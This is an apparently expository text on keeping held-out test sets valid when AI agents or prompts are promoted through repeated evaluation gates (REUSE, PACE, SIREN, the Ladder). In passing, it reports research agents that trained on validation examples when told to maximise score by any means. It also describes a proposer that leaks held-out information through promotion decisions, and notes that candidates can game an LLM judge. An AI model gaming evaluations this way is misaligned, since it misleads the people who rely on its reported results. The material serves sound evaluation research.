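In 2015, Dwork and colleagues showed how a held-out set can stay valid through many rounds of this kind. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, restate one of their results, which works by counting:

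1. Suppose the developer learns about the held-out set only through messages from the gate, and count the different sequences of messages that could occur. Call this number *M*.
2. Each sequence leads to one final candidate, so at most *M* candidates can ever result.
3. Treat all *M* as if someone had written them in advance, and choose a margin of error wide enough to cover all of them at once.

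With *n* cases and a risk δ that the margin fails for any of them, the margin is:

√[ ln(2*M* / δ) / (2*n*) ]

For 200 cases and a 5% risk, it gives:

| What the developer learns | Possible sequences | Margin on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 points |
| 20 yes-or-no answers | About 1 million | 21 points |
| 20 exact scores | 201²⁰ | 52 points |

These are worst-case margins that a real developer would rarely come close to, but they show why the gate should report as little as possible. A score out of 200 can take 201 values, so each score gives the developer far more information than a yes or no would.

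Dwork and colleagues also built mechanisms based on differential privacy, which add random noise to the answers so that no single case much affects what the developer learns.

The Ladder, designed by Blum and Hardt in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, is another way to reveal less about the held-out set. Competitors see a new score, which is rounded, only if their submission beats the best one so far. Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version that reports only "improved" or "not improved". Because most answers are "not improved", few sequences of answers are possible. With 50 submissions, there are over a thousand trillion ways to arrange yes and no, but only about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement. With 5,000 cases, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 200 cases, the same formula gives 12 and 24 points.

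### REUSE and its error budget

REUSE, which Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, applies this counting to promotion decisions. Each round has four steps:

1. A model or a developer proposes up to *K* candidates, using only the development cases and the gate's earlier decisions.
2. The gate runs each candidate and the incumbent on the same held-out set and applies the paired sign test.
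3. If any candidates pass a strict threshold, the gate promotes the one with the largest gain.
4. The proposer learns which candidate the gate promoted, if any. It sees no scores and no failed cases.

The threshold comes from dividing one error budget α, say 5%, over every comparison that could ever take place. Suppose the gate has made *p* promotions before round *t*. Those promotions could have fallen in C(*t* − 1, *p*) different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of *K* candidates. Each comparison in round *t* therefore receives:

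δ = α / [ *t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1) ]

The shares add up to at most α. If α is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement. By default, the sign test uses half of each share, and the other half goes to a running lower limit on the total improvement since the start. The proposer doesn't see this limit either.

REUSE would stop the optimiser with the 32 rewordings. At best, a rewording would produce four gains and no losses, far too few to pass, so the optimiser would get 32 rejections and no information about which ten to combine.

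Promotion decisions can still leak information about the held-out set. In one of the paper's proofs, a proposer attaches a harmless tweak to a small real improvement. The improvement is too small to pass the gate alone, so the gate promotes the pair only if the tweak happens to suit the held-out cases. Each promotion therefore identifies a lucky tweak, and the proposer then combines the lucky tweaks into a candidate with no real gain. Sun and colleagues show that a broad class of gates can stop such a proposer only if their threshold rises at roughly the rate REUSE uses.

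### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the gate on a program that classifies patches of forest by their main type of tree. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. They repeated the search 30 times with each rule and measured the true gains on 50,000 examples that no rule could use. With a held-out set of 2,000 examples, the results were:

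| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scorer, if better than the incumbent | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Paired test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Paired test at 5% divided by 1,600 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Picking the best scorer led to false promotions 19% of the time, but it ended with the same true gain as REUSE. The false promotions were mostly small regressions (the largest was 0.89 points), and later improvements made up for them. If only the final result of a search matters, this experiment gives little reason to prefer REUSE. False promotions matter more at a deployment gate, because users get every version it promotes.

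An ordinary 5% paired test removed 71 of the 75 false promotions, so most of the protection came from simply requiring statistical evidence.

REUSE's good final gain depended on screening as well as on its error budget. It first tested candidates on 20,000 development examples and sent only the promising ones to the held-out set. In a separate series of ten runs with the same settings, it queried the held-out set about four times per run. A variant that queried the set in every round also made no false promotions, but it promoted only one candidate per run.

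The task was much easier to evaluate than an agent because every example had a known label. The gate therefore needed no judge, and it was practical to run the tests thousands of times. If an LLM judge supplied the verdicts, REUSE would guarantee only that the judge's approval rate had really risen, and a candidate can raise that rate by gaming the judge.

### What REUSE would cost an agent gate

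Take a gate with 200 cases, one candidate per round and a 5% error budget, where each candidate changes the result on 20% of cases. Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest true gain that the test reliably detects:

√[ 2 × share of cases that change × ln(2/δ) / cases ]

In round 1, δ is 0.05/4, or 1.25%, and the smallest detectable gain is about 10 points. By round 20, after three promotions, there are 969 possible histories, δ has fallen to about six in a billion, and the smallest detectable gain has risen to about 20 points. Only 20% of cases change, so a candidate can't gain more than 20 points even if it wins all of them.

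Promotions use up much of the budget. If the gate had rejected every candidate before round 20, the figure would be about 14 points.

To detect a 5-point gain, the team would need about 810 cases in round 1 and 3,100 in round 20 after three promotions. Few agent teams have sets that large, so for most, REUSE is more useful as a guide to what the gate should reveal than as a rule to adopt in full.

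REUSE also promotes only proven improvements, which is too narrow a test for many releases. It is likely to reject any candidate that is just as good as the incumbent, even at half the price.

### A separate bet on each candidate

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a lighter rule that tests each candidate separately and carries nothing over from one to the next. The test works like a series of bets. The software starts with a stake of 1 and goes through the cases on which the candidate and the incumbent differ. A gain multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The gate promotes the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, which can happen after as few as eight gains, and rejects it if the cases run out first. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds even though the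 software checks the stake after every case.

PACE's experiments used small Qwen2.5 models whose prompts another model kept editing. Each rule for accepting edits was applied to the same 40 cases repeatedly, and 120 other cases showed whether the edits had helped. In one series on school mathematics problems, no large improvement was available and the agent's answers varied at random. The usual rule, which keeps an edit if the score went up, accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement on the other cases. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under this rule. PACE's rule accepted fewer than one edit per run.

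In another series, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal raised accuracy by more than 50 points. PACE accepted that edit and no others in every run. When removing a milder instruction would have raised accuracy by about 18 points, PACE raised it by 14 on average. Few real releases improve accuracy that much, and PACE would miss many smaller gains. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases performed about as well in most of these comparisons, consistent with the forest experiment.

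The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 20 candidates that are no better could produce one false promotion on average. The limit also holds only if the candidate's design doesn't depend on earlier results from the same cases. PACE would promote the combined rewording from the earlier example, with its 32 gains and 8 losses. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limitations but argues that stricter corrections are too likely to miss real improvements, since one of them missed the planted improvement altogether at a strict setting.

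### The winner's score

A team may want to report how good its chosen version is. The highest score is probably partly due to luck, so that version's score tends to fall on new cases, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a correction called SIREN. A team using it first finishes tuning and freezes a shortlist of prompts, then takes a pool of cases that were not used in tuning. SIREN splits the pool in half at random, uses one half to give each prompt a weight and the other to score the weighted mix, and averages the results over ten random splits. Its confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

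The experiments covered mathematics and law questions, with 11 models, two tuning methods and four budgets. Reporting the best scorer's result overstated the value SIREN estimates by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and tuning method. Across 176 comparisons, it was also wrong 67 times about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, while SIREN was wrong 9 times.

Those figures exaggerate the role of luck. At the setting used, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%, so SIREN's target is close to the average of the shortlist, and the best prompt may really be better than that. Another method in the same study picked a single winner on one half of the pool and scored it on the other half. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best scorer's, and that gap is a better estimate of how much luck contributed.

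For a team that will deploy one version, a sealed audit is simpler. The team sets some cases aside and runs them only once, on the final choice. Ordinary statistics then apply, however much the team searched beforehand. But the audit is no longer sealed if its results lead to another round of changes. A small audit can also detect only large differences. A team could therefore run the audit a few times a year, with new cases each time, and compare the current agent with the one from the previous audit. By then, small losses may have added up to one large enough to detect.

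### Does reuse do harm in practice?

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, with less damage than worst-case theory allows. According to Bertran and colleagues, Recht and colleagues built new test sets in 2019 for two famous image benchmarks. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements from one model to the next mostly carried over. In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 machine-learning competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

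Bertran and colleagues had Claude research agents try to improve models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. The agents received only scores from a validation set, and their progress on that set closely matched their progress on examples they never used. Telling the agents only "improved" or "not improved" worked as well as giving them scores.

The researchers attribute this to good strategies being short. They had another model compress each strategy into a 32-token note, and a fresh agent used the note and the training data to rebuild the original model. The rebuilt model matched the original, within a 5% tolerance, in 38 of 41 cases. A note that short can hold little information about quirks of the validation set.

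The agents did overfit when they could read the validation examples and had instructions to maximise the score by any means. Many then trained on those examples. In 38 of the 102 recorded improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen examples.

Agent teams have less protection than these studies suggest. Their validation sets mostly held 5,000 to 50,000 examples, while a typical reference set holds a few hundred. In the forest experiment, reuse inflated the best scorer's final gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and by 0.15 with 10,000. If that trend continued down to 200 examples, the inflation would be at least three times as large as with 2,000. An agent's prompt can also hold dozens of rules written for particular cases, so a short description may not capture it.

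There is less direct evidence on agents. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a model reads the records of an agent's runs, edits the agent's harness and tests the agent again. They used 45 command-line tasks for the editing, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to test it. The success rate on the 34 test tasks, averaged over three models, was 63.2% both before and after the editing. In a separate experiment that measured success on the tasks the system had learned from, the average rose from 67.6% to 69.7%.

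The researchers conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting. Their data show more clearly that it found few useful changes, because it gained only 2 points even on familiar tasks, and 34 tasks are too few to distinguish a 2-point gain from none. The results still support keeping separate test tasks, since scores on the familiar ones alone would have suggested progress. In the same paper, harness changes brought large gains in video games, such as from 43.3 to 77.5 on ARC-AGI-3 for Claude Opus 4.8. Those changes were each meant to suit one game, so the gains don't show that a changed harness would help on new tasks.

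The risk therefore depends on how many changes the team tests and how much detail it gets back. Testing a few hand-written changes a month probably does little damage if the team learns only whether each one passed. An automatic optimiser that makes hundreds of attempts and receives the result of every case is much more likely to overfit the set.

### Reading failures uses up cases

Developers improve agents mainly by reading failed runs, which gives them the kind of access that made Bertran's agents overfit. Someone also has to read failures to find wrong labels, and if a gate sends doubtful candidates to a person, that person is supposed to look at the evidence. REUSE's guarantee holds only if none of this information reaches whoever designs the next candidate.

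A reviewer who doesn't work on the agent can resolve part of the conflict by reading held-out failures and telling the developers only the decision. When a label is wrong, the reviewer can correct it for later candidates without describing the case. Any case a developer reads moves to the development set and needs a replacement in the held-out set.

Replacing only the failed cases would bias the held-out set. In the running example, the candidate passed 164 cases and failed 36. Suppose the gate promotes it and the team swaps those 36 for new cases of ordinary difficulty. If the agent repeats its earlier results on the 164, its score rises from 82% to about 97% even though it hasn't improved. The next candidate would be at a disadvantage, because on those 164 cases it could at best tie with the incumbent. The team should instead retire a random group of cases, passes and failures together,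 and then let the developers read all the retired cases.

**Limiting queries** takes the fewest resources. Developers can make most of their comparisons on the development set and submit a candidate to the gate only when it does clearly better there, as REUSE's screen does. The gate should return a verdict without scores for individual strata and keep a log of every query.

**Refreshing cases** gives stronger protection. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, argue that keeping the cases secret and correcting for the number of comparisons don't remove the dependence on earlier results. They recommend either new cases in every round or a method designed for reuse. Their general formula for new cases would require a lead of more than 24 points with 200 cases and 20 rounds, because it allows for every case changing. The paired sign test asks for much less. With 200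 cases, of which 40 change, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Gains needed out of 40 | Lead over the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary test at 5% | 26 | 6 points |
| PACE, if it decides on the last case | 28 | 8 points |
| REUSE, round 1 | 29 | 9 points |
| New cases each round, corrected for 20 rounds | 30 | 10 points |
| REUSE, round 20 after three promotions | 38 | 18 points |

Using 200 new cases each round keeps the threshold steady and lets the team read each batch afterwards, but 20 rounds would take 4,000 cases. If the team had all 4,000 at the start, it could keep them in one set under REUSE and still detect a gain of about 4 points in round 20, compared with about 11 points for a new batch of 200. However, the single set would need 20 times as many agent runs in each round, and nobody could read its failures.

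**Checking edits for leaked answers** catches the crudest kind of overfitting. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses a failed run by comparing it with one in which the agent knew the correct answer. Those answers could easily end up in the prompt, so a separate model checks each edit before it is tested. The model compares the edit with the failed training cases, counts the worked examples it adds, and sends suspicious edits back for revision. An edit must then improve results on the current batch of cases without worsening results on recent batches. The system uses a validation set to pick the best version after each pass through the training cases, and a separate test set for the final score.

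On one set of questions about telecom networks, HarnessEvolve beat the best competing method by 21.6 points, but that comparison is between whole systems and doesn't show how much the leak check contributed. A leak check also can't detect the 32 harmless rewordings, because none of them copies an answer. Wahi adds a warning for when the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. In suites as small as Wahi's, this warning would often appear by chance.

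The compression test is another check. When Bertran and colleagues gave a fresh agent a 128-token description of each strategy, it failed to reproduce any of the 38 overfitted results, but failed on only 6 of the 64 others. A team building an agent could describe a prompt change in a few sentences, have someone who has never seen the cases write the change from that description, and test both versions. If the rewritten version loses the gain, the original wording may have depended on details of the cases. A prompt with many specific but correct business rules could also fail this test, because the rules wouldn't fit in the description.
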